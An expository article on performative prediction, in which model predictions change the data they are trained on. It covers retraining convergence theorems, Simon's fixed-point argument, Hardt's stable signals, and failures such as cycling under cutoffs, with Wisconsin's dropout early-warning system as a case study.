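# Predictions that change behaviour: retraining, stability and manipulation

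## How a prediction can change what it predicts

Navigation apps forecast the travel time on each route, and drivers choose their routes by the forecast. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can cause a jam after a concert when an accident has partly blocked the main road. The app rates a small country road as the fastest way home, much of the audience takes it, and the country road jams. A prediction can also help make itself true, as with online video. A recommendation model predicts that a visitor will like a certain video, the platform puts that video at the top of the page, and the visitor becomes more likely to watch it, partly because it appeared first.

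Researchers call both cases performative prediction, because the prediction influences the outcome or data it is about. The video recommendation is self-fulfilling because using it makes the predicted outcome more likely, while the route forecast is self-defeating because using it makes the predicted outcome less likely. The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where it describes sentences such as "I promise" that perform an act instead of describing one. Economists and sociologists have argued about the effect for almost a century, but it became a distinct subject in machine learning only in 2020, when Juan Perdomo and colleagues included it in the mathematics of model training. In machine learning, a single model may score millions of people, and the next model is trained on what those people did afterward.

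### What fitting a model takes for granted

A predictive model is a rule that turns a description of a case into a guess about it. For example, a bank that wants to predict which borrowers will default collects records of past loans. Each record pairs an input (the borrower's income, debts and payment history) with an output (whether the borrower defaulted). The model contains adjustable numbers called parameters, written together as θ. Fitting the model means searching for the parameter values that bring its guesses closest to the recorded outputs.

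The bank needs a loss to measure closeness. A loss is the penalty for one wrong prediction, and a common choice is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome. Default counts as 1 and repayment as 0, so if the model gives a borrower a 0.2 chance of default, the loss is 0.8² = 0.64 if she defaults and 0.2² = 0.04 if she repays. The risk of a model is its average loss over a population. Suppose 20% of borrowers with a certain profile default. Predicting 0.2 for all of them has a risk of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. Predicting 0.3 has a risk of 0.17, and no single prediction does better than 0.2, so the best fit for this profile is the observed default rate.

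Risk therefore depends on the data as well as on the model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, write it as Risk(θ, D), where D is the distribution of the data, meaning how often each combination of features and outcome occurs. Standard theory treats D as fixed, so borrowers are assumed to keep arriving and defaulting at the same rates whatever model the bank deploys. This assumption is accurate enough for weather forecasts, but it often fails for forecasts about people, who may hear of the forecast or be treated differently because of it.

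### Three ways in which the data react

A prediction can change the outcome it predicts. In the lending case, Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a borrower with a high predicted risk may get a higher interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay and pushes defaults above what the model predicted. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) compares two hospital models. A high predicted risk of death can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. A high predicted risk of readmission can prompt a follow-up visit, and the patient then stays out of hospital. The mortality model looks accurate and the readmission model looks wrong, even though using the readmission model may have had the effect the hospital wanted.

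People can also change their features, the inputs the model uses. A loan applicant who learns which payment patterns score well may adopt them. If the applicant is no better able to repay than before, the old link between payment pattern and repayment weakens. Similarly, a patient who knows that high-risk patients receive extra care may exaggerate symptoms at the discharge interview.

Finally, a prediction can change which cases are recorded. A bank sees whether someone repays only if it has granted the loan, so when a bank lends on a model's advice, its next set of records comes from the people the last model approved. Fybish and Susnjak describe a slower version, in which decisions shrink one group's share of the data from round to round until, in extreme cases, the group disappears from it. All of these changes can happen at once in the same lending business.

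### The distribution map and retraining

Perdomo and colleagues represent all these mechanisms with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ. The map accounts for higher interest rates, exaggerated symptoms and missing records, but not for changes with other causes, such as an ageing population. In its basic form, deploying the same model always produces the same distribution, whatever came before. This is a simplification, since a borrower who defaulted under last year's model has a worse credit history under this year's.

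Organisations usually deal with drifting data by retraining. They fit a new model to the data produced under the last one, deploy it, and repeat. If θ₀ is the model already in use, θ₁ is the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θ₀)). Deploying θ₁ changes the data to D(θ₁), and the organisation then fits θ₂ to those data.

Invented numbers for the loan example illustrate the loop. Suppose that borrowers with the profile above default 20% of the time at the bank's ordinary interest rate, and that for each percentage point of predicted default, the bank raises the interest rate enough to add half a percentage point of actual default. A prediction p then produces a default rate of 0.2 + 0.5p. The model fitted to the old records predicts 20%, and 30% of the borrowers default. The refitted model predicts 30%, and 35% default. After another refit, the model predicts 35%, and 37.5% default. With further refits,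 both figures approach 40%, where they stop changing because a prediction of 40% produces a default rate of 40%.

That 40% is a fixed point, a prediction that equals what will happen once it has been made. A model at such a point is stable, meaning that it is the best fit to the data its own use produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. Retraining does not always lead to a stable model. Whether it does depends largely on how strongly the model's predictions affect the data.

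### Morgenstern's doubt and Merton's bank

The question of whether such a point must exist is older than machine learning. In the 1920s, many economists hoped to chart the business cycle with new statistical methods, but Oskar Morgenstern thought that public forecasts of the economy were bound to fail. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, his objection in *Wirtschaftsprognose* (1928) was that a forecast published with authority and reach causes economic activity that alters the outcome being forecast. He thought this problem arose only with social events and made them impossible to predict.

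People's reactions to a prediction can push events towards it as well as away from it. The sociologist Robert Merton made this case in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) with a parable about a solvent bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent, depositors rush to withdraw their savings, and the withdrawals ruin it. Merton contrasted this with Halley's comet, whose orbit is not affected by predictions of its return.

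Merton's main concern was racial prejudice. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions, saying that Black workers broke strikes. After the First World War, thousands of the excluded workers were jobless and took jobs with employers whose staff were on strike, and the unionists counted this as proof. Merton noted that the strikebreaking had virtually disappeared in industries where unions had since admitted Black workers. He called the result a "reign of error", because the false prophet can always cite what happened in his own defence. Anyone who fits a model to records made under an earlier model risks making the same mistake.

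Merton used "self-fulfilling" only for beliefs that were false at the start, a condition that most current usage drops. He called a self-defeating prophecy a "suicidal prophecy". According to the handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), the philosopher Karl Popper called a prediction's influence on its own outcome the "Oedipus effect".

### Simon's argument

Two papers from 1954 used mathematics to answer Morgenstern's pessimism. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) distinguished private predictions, which nobody acts on because nobody hears them, from public ones, and asked when a public prediction can change events and still come true. They studied a market where suppliers plan according to the price they expect, which in turn depends on the published forecast. Herbert Simon asked the same question about elections, where voters may move towards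 the candidate who leads in the forecast (the bandwagon effect) or the one who trails (the underdog effect). *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, by Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, notes that researchers still disagree about how strong either effect is, but Simon's argument does not depend on their strength.

A forecaster publishes a prediction p, between 0 and 1, of a candidate's vote share, and the candidate then receives a share R(p). On a square graph with p along the bottom and R(p) up the side, the forecast and the result are equal along the rising diagonal. When the forecast is 0, the result cannot be lower than 0, so the curve starts on or above the diagonal. When the forecast is 1, the result cannot be higher than 1, so the curve ends on or below the diagonal. If the curve is continuous, with no breaks, it must touch the diagonal somewhere. There R(p)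 = p, and the forecast comes true after publication.

R(p) − p is at least 0 when p = 0 and at most 0 when p = 1, so by the intermediate value theorem it equals 0 for some p from 0 to 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same conclusion for forecasts of several quantities at once, if the quantities are bounded and the responses are continuous.

Suppose that a candidate would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Under an underdog effect, she loses one point of support for every two points by which the forecast exceeds 50%, so R(p) = 0.60 − 0.5(p − 0.5). Under a bandwagon effect of the same size, she gains one point instead, so R(p) = 0.60 + 0.5(p − 0.5).

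| Published forecast | Result with an underdog effect | Result with a bandwagon effect |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 56.7% | 56.7% | 63.3% |
| 60% | 55% | 65% |
| 70% | 50% | 70% |

If a pollster publishes a forecast of 60% that would have been correct if kept private, it will be wrong by five points under either an underdog effect or a bandwagon effect. The forecast that remains correct after publication is 56.7% with the underdog effect, which solves p = 0.85 − 0.5p, and 70% with the bandwagon effect.

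The argument works only if the result changes continuously with the forecast. Suppose instead that the candidate wins 55% whenever the forecast gives her half the vote or less, and 45% whenever it gives her more, because a tenth of voters support her but switch sides once she looks safe. Every forecast up to 50% is too low and every forecast above 50% is too high. The curve jumps over the diagonal, so no public forecast of her share can be right. If her result instead falls steadily from 55% to 45% as the forecast rises from 49% to 51%, the curve crosses the diagonal at exactly 50%, and that forecast would be right. This crossing is fragile, though, because a forecast of 50.2% would produce a result of 49%.

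Critics have questioned the assumption of continuity. The cosmologist John Barrow, in a letter to *Times Higher Education* in 1998, objected that Brouwer's theorem does not apply to discrete things such as choices. He is plainly right about a single person, since someone who hears which of two actions she will take, and always takes the other, has no fixed point. The essay *Fixed points and free will* generalises the example to any list of two or more actions. The objection is much weaker for a large electorate. If a million voters change their minds at different values of the forecast, the result moves in steps of a millionth, and some forecast will be right to within about a vote. But there may be no accurate forecast if many of them switch at the same value, as in the example of the jump. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982), a philosophical reply to Simon, contends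 that the burden of his proof was never really mathematical. This is fair at least in that continuity is an assumption about how people behave, which no theorem can supply.

The reassuring result fails in some economies that look well behaved. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended Grunberg and Modigliani's work to general exchange under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

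### What a crossing leaves open

Even where a crossing exists, the proof gives no practical way to find it. The pollster in the table could solve for 56.7% only because the response curve was given. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, stresses that a real forecaster would need to know every relation in the model, including how far people will believe the forecast. Different degrees of belief produce different curves with different crossings. He also cites a 1964 paper by Rothschild on farm prices. In that paper, a perfect public forecast lets the price settle in shrinking swings, under suitable stability conditions, while an imperfect one keeps it from ever reaching equilibrium.

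Correct public forecasts are somewhat easier to make in Palacio-Vera's own model. People in the model revise their expectations after each error, and the outcome depends on whether they avoid the crowd or follow it. Where a significant share avoid it, as drivers do in traffic, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster does not know how many people believe it. Where nearly everyone follows the crowd, as in a bank run, the accuracy of a public forecast depends mostly on whether people believe it. A forecast that everyone believes can come true even if the forecaster could not have predicted the outcome in private.

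The proof also does not limit how many times the curve can cross the diagonal. A bank, for example, may have one fixed point where depositors expect calm and another where they expect collapse.

A prediction can come true and still lead to a bad outcome. The rumour about Merton's bank came true. The loan model's prediction of a 40% default rate also comes true, but that rate is twice what the same borrowers would have had at the ordinary interest rate. A bank that checked the model's predictions against its records would find no error to correct.

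The economists of 1954 considered a forecaster who issues one number about the aggregate. At a crossing, that number has zero error, so no other forecast could be more accurate. A machine-learning model makes separate predictions for many individuals, using features that may also shift in response, and it usually lacks the flexibility or the information to get them all right. Some error then remains even when the model is stable, and another model might have less error on the data that its own use would produce.

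## When repeated retraining settles on a stable model

In the loan example, each refit halves the distance to the stable prediction of 40%, because each extra point of predicted default adds only half a point of actual default. In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles in the same way for models with any number of parameters, as long as the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. How weak the response must be depends on two properties of the loss.

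### The conditions of the theorem

The sensitivity, ε, is the strength of the reaction. When the parameters change by some distance, the data distribution can move by at most ε times that distance. The theorem uses the earth mover's distance (or Wasserstein-1 distance) for the distribution, which is the smallest average distance the individual cases must shift to turn one distribution into the other. Raising a population's default rate from 30% to 35% means changing five borrowers in every hundred from 0 to 1, so the distance is 0.05. In the loan example, the prediction is the only parameter, and raising it by 0.1 raises the default rate by 0.05, so the sensitivity is 0.5.

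The loss must also be strongly convex in the parameters. This means that its graph against the parameters is a bowl with no flat stretches, and γ is a lower limit on the bowl's curvature. The squared loss (p − y)², where p is the prediction and y the outcome, has a curvature of 2 everywhere, so γ = 2. Curvature matters because a small change in the data tilts the bowl slightly, which barely moves the lowest point if the bowl is steep but can move it far if the bowl is nearly flat.

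The third quantity, β, measures how much the data can tilt the bowl. The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter, and the average gradient is zero at the bottom of the bowl. The theorem requires the gradient to be β-Lipschitz in the data, which means moving a case by some distance changes its gradient by at most β times that distance. The slope of the squared loss is 2(p − y), so changing y by 1 changes the slope by 2, and β = 2.

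If εβ/γ is below 1, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. After k rounds, the distance to the stable model is at most (εβ/γ)ᵏ times the starting distance. In the loan example, the ratio is 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.5, which matches the halving seen above.

### Why retraining converges

The proof compares two models, θ and φ, over one round of retraining, in which each is deployed and then refit on the data it produces. The two datasets differ by at most ε times the distance between θ and φ. At any fixed parameter values, the average gradients on the two datasets therefore differ by at most εβ times that distance.

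The model fitted to φ's data minimises the average loss on that data, so its average gradient there is zero. On θ's data, its average gradient is then at most εβ times the distance between θ and φ. Because the average loss has curvature of at least γ, a model whose average gradient on θ's data has size s is at most s/γ from the model fitted to θ's data. The two refitted models are therefore at most εβ/γ times as far apart as θ and φ were.

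A map is a contraction if it brings any two points closer together by at least a fixed factor. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, a contraction has exactly one fixed point, and applying the map repeatedly converges to that point from any starting point. A stable model is a fixed point of refitting, so if refitting is a contraction, there is exactly one stable model and repeated retraining converges to it from any initial model.

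Simon showed that a correct public forecast exists, but not how to find it. Here retraining itself finds the fixed point, but the theorem needs a stronger assumption, that the reaction is weak as well as continuous. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out, the newer theorem assumes less in one respect, because it does not require that any model be able to predict perfectly. It is also easier to guarantee that a stable model exists than that retraining will reach one. Perdomo and colleagues show that one exists whenever the loss is convex and continuous, the parameters stay within a closed and bounded region, and the sensitivity is finite, however large.

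Because εβ/γ is a worst-case figure, retraining can still settle when it is above 1, but the theorem no longer guarantees this, and in some examples retraining fails.

When the ratio is below 1, retraining converges more slowly the closer the ratio is to 1. Cutting the initial error to a thousandth takes 10 rounds if the ratio is 0.5, 66 if it is 0.9 and 688 if it is 0.99. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, observe that a large social media platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. At 36 deployments a year, 688 rounds would take 19 years. Their procedure first builds a random mixture of models and then averages the models' parameters. The number of deployments it needs does not grow as the ratio approaches 1, and it finds a stable model even when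 the ratio is exactly 1. Fitting each model to data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one can also improve on plain retraining. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* proves that methods of this kind converge on a broader class of problems.

### Simulated loan applicants

Perdomo and colleagues applied the theorem to a simulated lender. They used real credit records from Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions, with features such as monthly income and the number of open credit lines. They selected equal numbers of people who had and had not defaulted. The lender predicted default with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability. They added a penalty on large weights to make the loss strongly convex, because the ordinary loss for logistic regression is only convex.

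A formula determined how applicants reacted to the model. Each applicant wants a low predicted risk of default and can change some features, such as the number of credit lines, but not others, such as age. The formula penalises a change by its squared size divided by 2ε, so a larger ε means a smaller penalty. To balance this penalty against the benefit of a better score, every applicant shifts each changeable feature by ε times its weight in the model. If a changeable feature has a weight of 0.3 and ε is 1, every applicant lowers it by 0.3. The shift does not affect whether they default. When the lender changes the weights, each applicant's features move by at most ε times the size of that change, so ε is also the sensitivity in the theorem.

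The researchers ran the simulation with ε set to 0.01, 1, 100 and 1,000. Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was too large, as one would expect from the theorem. But the researchers chose ε themselves, so the simulation cannot show which case resembles a real loan market. Real applicants also rarely know a model's weights, and some can change their records far more easily than others.

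### Small updates and limited data

So far, each round has meant a complete refit on unlimited data. Many systems instead adjust the current model slightly as new data arrive. In repeated gradient descent, the organisation measures the average gradient on the current data, moves the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the loss, and deploys the result. With a step size of 0.1, the loan model goes from 20% to 22% and then to 23.8%, covering a tenth of the remaining distance to 40% each time. It approaches the same value as full refits do, but more slowly.

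The 2020 paper proved that full refits converge when the sensitivity ε is below γ/β, but for gradient steps, even very small ones, its proof required ε below γ/(β + γ). Perdomo and colleagues asked whether this gap was real or came from their method of proof. A later analysis, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner set out in their survey, showed that it came from the proof. Gradient steps converge over the whole range up to γ/β, provided that the gradient also changes smoothly with the parameters. Within that range, the downhill direction on today's data always makes an angle of less than 90° with the downhill direction on the data that the stable model would produce. A small enough step therefore also reduces the loss on the stable model's data, even though nobody has seen that data yet. The difference between the two directions also shrinks as the model gets closer to the stable one.

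Limited data add random error to every refit. Perdomo and colleagues showed that, with enough cases per round, retraining very probably enters a small neighbourhood of the stable model and stays there, but their proof requires ε to be below half the usual limit. It also requires very many cases, because the sample has to be close to the whole distribution in earth mover's distance, which is hard when each case has many features. If each case consists of ten numbers, halving the size of the neighbourhood multiplies the required sample by about a thousand.

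Stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model after every case, avoids this explosion. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that it converges over the full range up to γ/β if the step size shrinks at the right rate and the gradients are not too noisy. The expected squared distance to the stable model falls roughly in proportion to one over the number of updates. The organisation can deploy the model after every update ("greedy" deployment) or collect more cases and make many updates before deploying ("lazy" deployment). Lazy deployment uses more data but fewer deployments. Greedy deployment works well when the reaction is weak. When the reaction is strong, lazy deployment converges faster because each round of updates comes closer to a full refit.

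### How often the conditions hold

An organisation that uses a simple model can choose a strongly convex loss, for instance by penalising large parameters. But the loss of a neural network is not convex in its parameters, so the theorem does not cover the models behind most large recommendation systems. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel start from this limitation in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* and look for conditions that suit neural networks.

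An organisation has much less control over how strongly people react. Farina and Perdomo call the usual restrictions on a model's influence "patently false in practice". They are thinking of decisions with a cutoff, such as a hospital treating every patient whose predicted risk exceeds 20%. If a new model raises a patient's predicted risk from 19.9% to 20.1%, the patient receives treatment, and the likely outcome changes abruptly. When many patients have nearly the same score, a tiny change in the parameters moves all of them across the cutoff at once, and no finite ε describes the effect. If scores are spread out, only a few patients cross at a time, and the data for the whole population may still change gradually. Strong reactions are a problem even without cutoffs. A video platform decides which videos to put at the top of the page, and a video's position may affect watch time more than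 the video itself does.

### A signal that does not depend on the model

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what retraining does when the model's influence is strong. His answer depends on how outcomes arise. He assumes that some part of each outcome would be there whatever the model predicted, and he calls this part the stable signal. In his main example, a platform predicts how long visitors will watch each video and gives videos with high predictions a more prominent place. The expected watch time of a video is

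αf* + βf,

where f* is the stable signal, perhaps the video's quality, α is the weight of that signal, and f is the prediction in use.

In Hardt's model, β is the strength of the feedback, meaning the number of extra minutes that people watch for each extra minute predicted. The rest of this section uses β only in this sense, and not to describe the loss function, as the theorem above did.

With squared loss, the best prediction for a video is its average watch time. The average under the old prediction f(t) is αf* + βf(t), so retraining gives

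f(t+1) = αf* + βf(t).

The table below shows how the results depend on α and β for a single video with f* = 10 minutes and a starting prediction of 0. The penalty δ in the last row is explained after the table.

| Signal weight α | Feedback β | Penalty δ | First four predictions | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0, 10, 15, 17.5 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0, 1, 1.9, 2.71 | 10 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0, 10, 25, 47.5 | none |
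| 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0, 5, 8.75, 11.56 | 20 |

The first row restates the loan example. Each round halves the previous prediction and then adds the signal again. The effect of the starting prediction shrinks towards zero, and the signal's contributions add up to 10 + 5 + 2.5 + …, which approaches 20. In general, without a penalty, retraining converges to αf*/(1 − β) whenever β is between −1 and 1.

The second row represents a platform where 90% of the outcome comes from the model and 10% from the video. Even so, the prediction settles on f* exactly, because each round keeps only nine tenths of the old prediction while the signal from the video enters again at full strength. Ordinary contraction explains the convergence, since β is below 1. Hardt's formula also describes the stable model, which in this case predicts the quality of the video and does not depend on the first model.

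Convergence is slow, though. After 10 rounds the prediction is 6.5 minutes, and it takes 22 rounds to reach 9. Suppose a second video has a signal of 8 minutes, and the first model mistakenly predicted 15 minutes for it and 5 for the better video. The worse video then keeps the higher prediction until the 18th round of retraining. A platform that retrains once a month would promote the wrong video for almost a year and a half.

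### What a penalty changes

In the third row, each predicted minute adds a minute and a half of watching, and the predictions grow without limit. Real watch time cannot, because visitors have limited time, so the formula must eventually fail. Within the range where it holds, each retraining makes the model worse.

Hardt's remedy is to penalise large predictions. The platform minimises the average of (f − Y)² + δf², where Y is the actual watch time and δ is a number that the platform chooses. Engineers usually add such penalties, a practice called regularisation, to stop a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data. Here the penalty weakens the feedback. The best prediction is now the average watch time divided by 1 + δ, so the update becomes

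f(t+1) = (αf* + βf(t))/(1 + δ).

With β = 1.5 and δ = 1, each new prediction now includes 0.75 times the old one instead of 1.5 times, and retraining converges to αf*/(1 + δ − β) = 20. For positive feedback, any δ greater than β − 1 is enough for convergence. A penalty has the same effect in the 2020 theorem, because it increases the curvature of the loss and so lowers the ratio that must stay below 1.

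When the platform predicts the limit of 20 minutes, people watch for 10 + 1.5 × 20 = 40 minutes on average, so the limit is not an accurate forecast. It also depends on the penalty, and would be 6.7 minutes with δ = 2. However, the limits still rank the videos in the same order as their stable signals. With δ = 1, each video's limit is twice its stable signal, so a video with a signal of 12 minutes has a limit of 24 and still ranks above one with a signal of 10. Another sufficiently large penalty would multiply all the signals by a different positive number and leave the ranking unchanged.

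Without the penalty, the formula still has a fixed point, at 10/(1 − 1.5) = −20. A prediction of −20 reproduces itself, because 10 + 1.5 × (−20) = −20, but a negative watch time is meaningless. Retraining also moves away from this point unless it starts exactly there. The fixed point multiplies every signal by −2, so it would rank the best videos last. The penalised model is therefore useful for ranking, but it is a poor guide to how long people will watch.

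### Keeping only the direction

If a platform needs only a ranking, it can use normalization instead of a penalty. It treats its predictions as a vector with one coordinate per video. The vector's direction gives the videos' relative scores, and its length gives their overall level. After every refit, the platform rescales the vector to length 1 before deploying it, so feedback cannot make the predictions grow.

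Suppose two videos have stable signals of 0.8 and 0.6, but the first model scores them 0.6 and 0.8. With α = 1 and β = 1.5, the refitted predictions are 1.7 and 1.8, which rescale to about 0.69 and 0.73. The next round gives about 0.73 and 0.68, so the model now ranks the videos correctly. Hardt proves that the direction of the predictions converges to that of the stable signal however strong the positive feedback is, unless the first model points in exactly the opposite direction. If the signal has length 1, the tangent of half the angle between the predictions and the signal is multiplied by at most β/(α + β) in each round. That factor is 0.6 here but would be 0.99 if β were 99, so very strong feedback makes convergence very slow.

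### Measuring the feedback in two steps

In Hardt's model, the strength of the feedback, β, can be calculated from two rounds of retraining. The signal contributes the same amount to every round, so it does not affect the ratio of the second change in the prediction to the first. Without a penalty, this ratio equals β. In the first row of the table, the prediction rises by 10 and then by 5, so β = 0.5. With a penalty, β is the ratio multiplied by 1 + δ. In the last row, the changes are 5 and 3.75, so the ratio is 0.75 and β = 0.75 × 2 = 1.5.

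Once the platform knows β, it can calculate the signal's contribution, αf*, and then the stable prediction without waiting for later rounds. From the sequence 0, 10, 15, it can calculate a limit of 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20. The method cannot separate α from f* because only their product affects the data, but neither the stable prediction nor the ranking requires their separate values.

This calculation can be badly wrong if the environment changes between the two rounds. Suppose the true feedback is 0.5, but a holiday raises the signal from 10 to 12 before the second refit. The predictions are then 0, 10 and 17. They rise by 10 and then by 7, so the platform would estimate the feedback at 0.7 and the stable prediction at 33 minutes. If the signal stays at 12, the correct stable prediction is 24 minutes. Hardt notes that when the signal or feedback varies over time, the ratio of successive changes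 no longer isolates β without further assumptions.

### What the result assumes

Hardt's theory allows the mix of cases to change in almost any way. A new model may bring in different visitors or make some videos a hundred times more common in the data, and the best prediction for each video is still its average watch time. The 2020 theorem is more restrictive, because every shift in the features counts towards ε. Hardt's theory does require every kind of case to keep appearing in the data, since a model can't learn the watch time of a video that the platform never shows. The model must also be flexible enough to match the average for each kind of case.

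The more demanding assumption is that the best prediction responds linearly to the old one. For squared loss, this means that average watch time changes by the same amount for each extra predicted minute. Hardt extends the result to yes-or-no outcomes such as clicks, provided that the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of a click) respond linearly, though the probability itself may follow a curve. He also covers updates from single cases, under limits on the noise and the features. These small updates can settle where full refits fail. With negative feedback of β = −1.5 and a signal of 10, full refits without a penalty give 0, 10, −5, 17.5 and swing ever more widely, but small enough steps converge to the stable value of 4.

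Retraining is guaranteed to preserve the ranking only if feedback is equally strong for all items. Hardt allows β to differ between items and shows that retraining still converges if the penalty is large enough for the strongest feedback, but each signal is then multiplied by its own factor. Suppose one video has a signal of 10 and feedback of 0.5, perhaps because its thumbnail attracts attention near the top, and another has a signal of 12 and feedback of 0.2. Without a penalty, their stable predictions are 20 and 15, so the video with the weaker signal ranks higher. Nothing in a recommendation system makes equal feedback likely, which weakens Hardt's conclusion that retraining preserves rankings.

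A stable signal is anything that would affect the outcome regardless of the prediction, which need not be quality. For watch time, it could include a misleading title or a famous presenter, and retraining would preserve these advantages too. The signal may also shift over the years if recommendations change what people like, in which case the model has influenced something that was assumed to be independent of it.

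Some outcomes may have no stable signal. Among several equally good songs, people may listen to whichever one the platform recommends, and the price of a collectible may depend almost entirely on what buyers expect others to pay. With no signal, the update is f(t+1) = βf(t). Differences between the songs' predictions die out if β is between 0 and 1, and grow if it is above 1. If β is exactly 1, every prediction is self-fulfilling, and retraining preserves whatever differences the first model contained. Normalization does not help in this case, because it rescales the predictions after every round without changing their order. A ranking that began by accident therefore stays in place for as long as the platform uses it.

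## When retraining cycles, diverges or has no stable model

Suppose a school gives extra help to every student whose predicted risk of dropping out is above 1/2. Students who get help graduate (outcome 0), and students who don't drop out (outcome 1). If the model predicts 0 for everyone, nobody gets help and everyone drops out. The refitted model predicts 1, so everyone gets help and graduates, and the next refit goes back to 0. The predictions alternate between 0 and 1 for as long as the school keeps retraining, and each model is wrong for every student.

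The school is an invented setting for a counterexample from Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in which the outcome drops from 1 to 0 as the prediction passes 1/2. No model is stable, because any prediction up to 1/2 produces the outcome 1, so retraining changes the prediction to 1, and any prediction above 1/2 produces the outcome 0, so retraining changes it to 0. The election forecast in which a tenth of the voters switched sides at 50% failed in the same way, because the response jumped over the diagonal. The squared loss is as curved and smooth as the convergence theorem requires, but because of the jump, the response has no finite sensitivity.

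### Failure without a jump

Retraining can also fail when a stable model exists. Suppose a hospital gives more follow-up care to patients with a higher predicted risk of readmission, and a prediction p leads to a readmission rate of 0.6 − p. A prediction of 30% would be stable. But if the hospital starts by predicting 20%, 40% of patients return. The refitted model then predicts 40%, so 20% return, and the predictions keep alternating between 20% and 40%. If the care has a stronger effect and the rate is 0.75 − 1.5p, a prediction of 30% is still stable, but retraining moves away from it. Starting from 25%, the predictions go to 37.5%, 18.75% and 46.9%. The theorem's ratio εβ/γ, in which β again measures how far the data can tilt the loss, is 1 in the cycling example and 1.5 in the diverging one.

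If the loss has no curvature, even a very weak response can cause a cycle. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the model is a single number θ between −1 and 1, the outcome is εθ, and the loss is proportional to θ times the outcome. For a fixed nonzero outcome, the loss is a straight line in θ, so the best fit lies at one end of the range. After any positive θ, the outcome is positive and the best fit is −1. The outcome then turns negative and the best fit is 1. The stable model is θ = 0, but from any other starting point retraining jumps between −1 and 1, however small ε is.

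### Wisconsin's early-warning system

Cutoffs like the invented school's are common because help is often scarce and a student either gets it or doesn't. Many American schools use early-warning systems, which predict who will drop out so that staff can decide whom to help. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated one of these systems with data on more than 200,000 students from 2013 to 2021.

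Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction launched its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. The model used over 40 features, including test scores, family income and school size, to estimate the chance that each student in grades 5 to 8 would graduate from high school on time. Cutoffs on this score divided students into low, moderate and high risk. School staff could see the results online, and counsellors mainly used them to decide which new ninth-graders to look at first. The categories separated students well, with nearly 97% of the low-risk group graduating on time, compared with 70% of the high-risk group and about 90% of students across the state.

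Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the system helped students with a regression discontinuity design, which compares students whose scores fall just on either side of a cutoff. These students are nearly alike but carry different risk labels, so a sudden difference in their graduation rates would be an effect of the label and whatever help came with it. The researchers estimated that the higher-risk label raised a student's chance of graduating on time by 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2% to 12%. The data are consistent with a useful effect or with no effect, and this was also true among only the schools that actively used the system.

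The result may have been weak because schools lacked the guidance or money to help the students labelled high-risk. The department recommended looking at these students first, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the department gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores and did not systematically record what they did. Evidence of benefit elsewhere is also limited. In a randomised trial in 73 Midwestern schools, which Perdomo and colleagues describe, early-warning systems slightly reduced chronic absence after a year but had no detectable effect on the other outcomes.

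The Wisconsin study cannot exclude a jump of zero in graduation at the cutoff, but *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites it as empirical evidence of a discontinuous jump there. Farina and Perdomo also write that students below the cutoff are much more likely to graduate than students above it. Over the whole population the reverse is true, as the 70% and 97% figures show.

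Still, a jump of only five percentage points would leave some students without a stable prediction. Suppose that a school helps students whose predicted chance of graduating is 80% or less, and that help adds five points. If the model predicts 78% for a student who has a 78% chance without help, she gets help and her chance rises to 83%. But if it predicts 83%, she gets no help and her chance is 78%. A student with a 70% chance without help has a stable prediction of 75%, because that is still below the cutoff and she keeps the help. Only students whose chance without help lies between 75% and 80% have no stable prediction, so in a real system predictions might cycle for a small group and stabilise for everyone else. In Wisconsin any such cycle would also be slow, because students scored in grade 8 finish high school four years later, and only then can their outcomes enter the training data.

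Perdomo and colleagues also question whether schools need individual scores. Features of a student's school and district predict dropping out almost as well as the full model, and five schools account for 10% of all dropouts in the state. The researchers argue that directing help to students by school and district would have raised graduation at least as much. A student's own score would then no longer determine whether she gets help, but there would still be a cutoff between schools.

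### Stable models that exist but are hard to find

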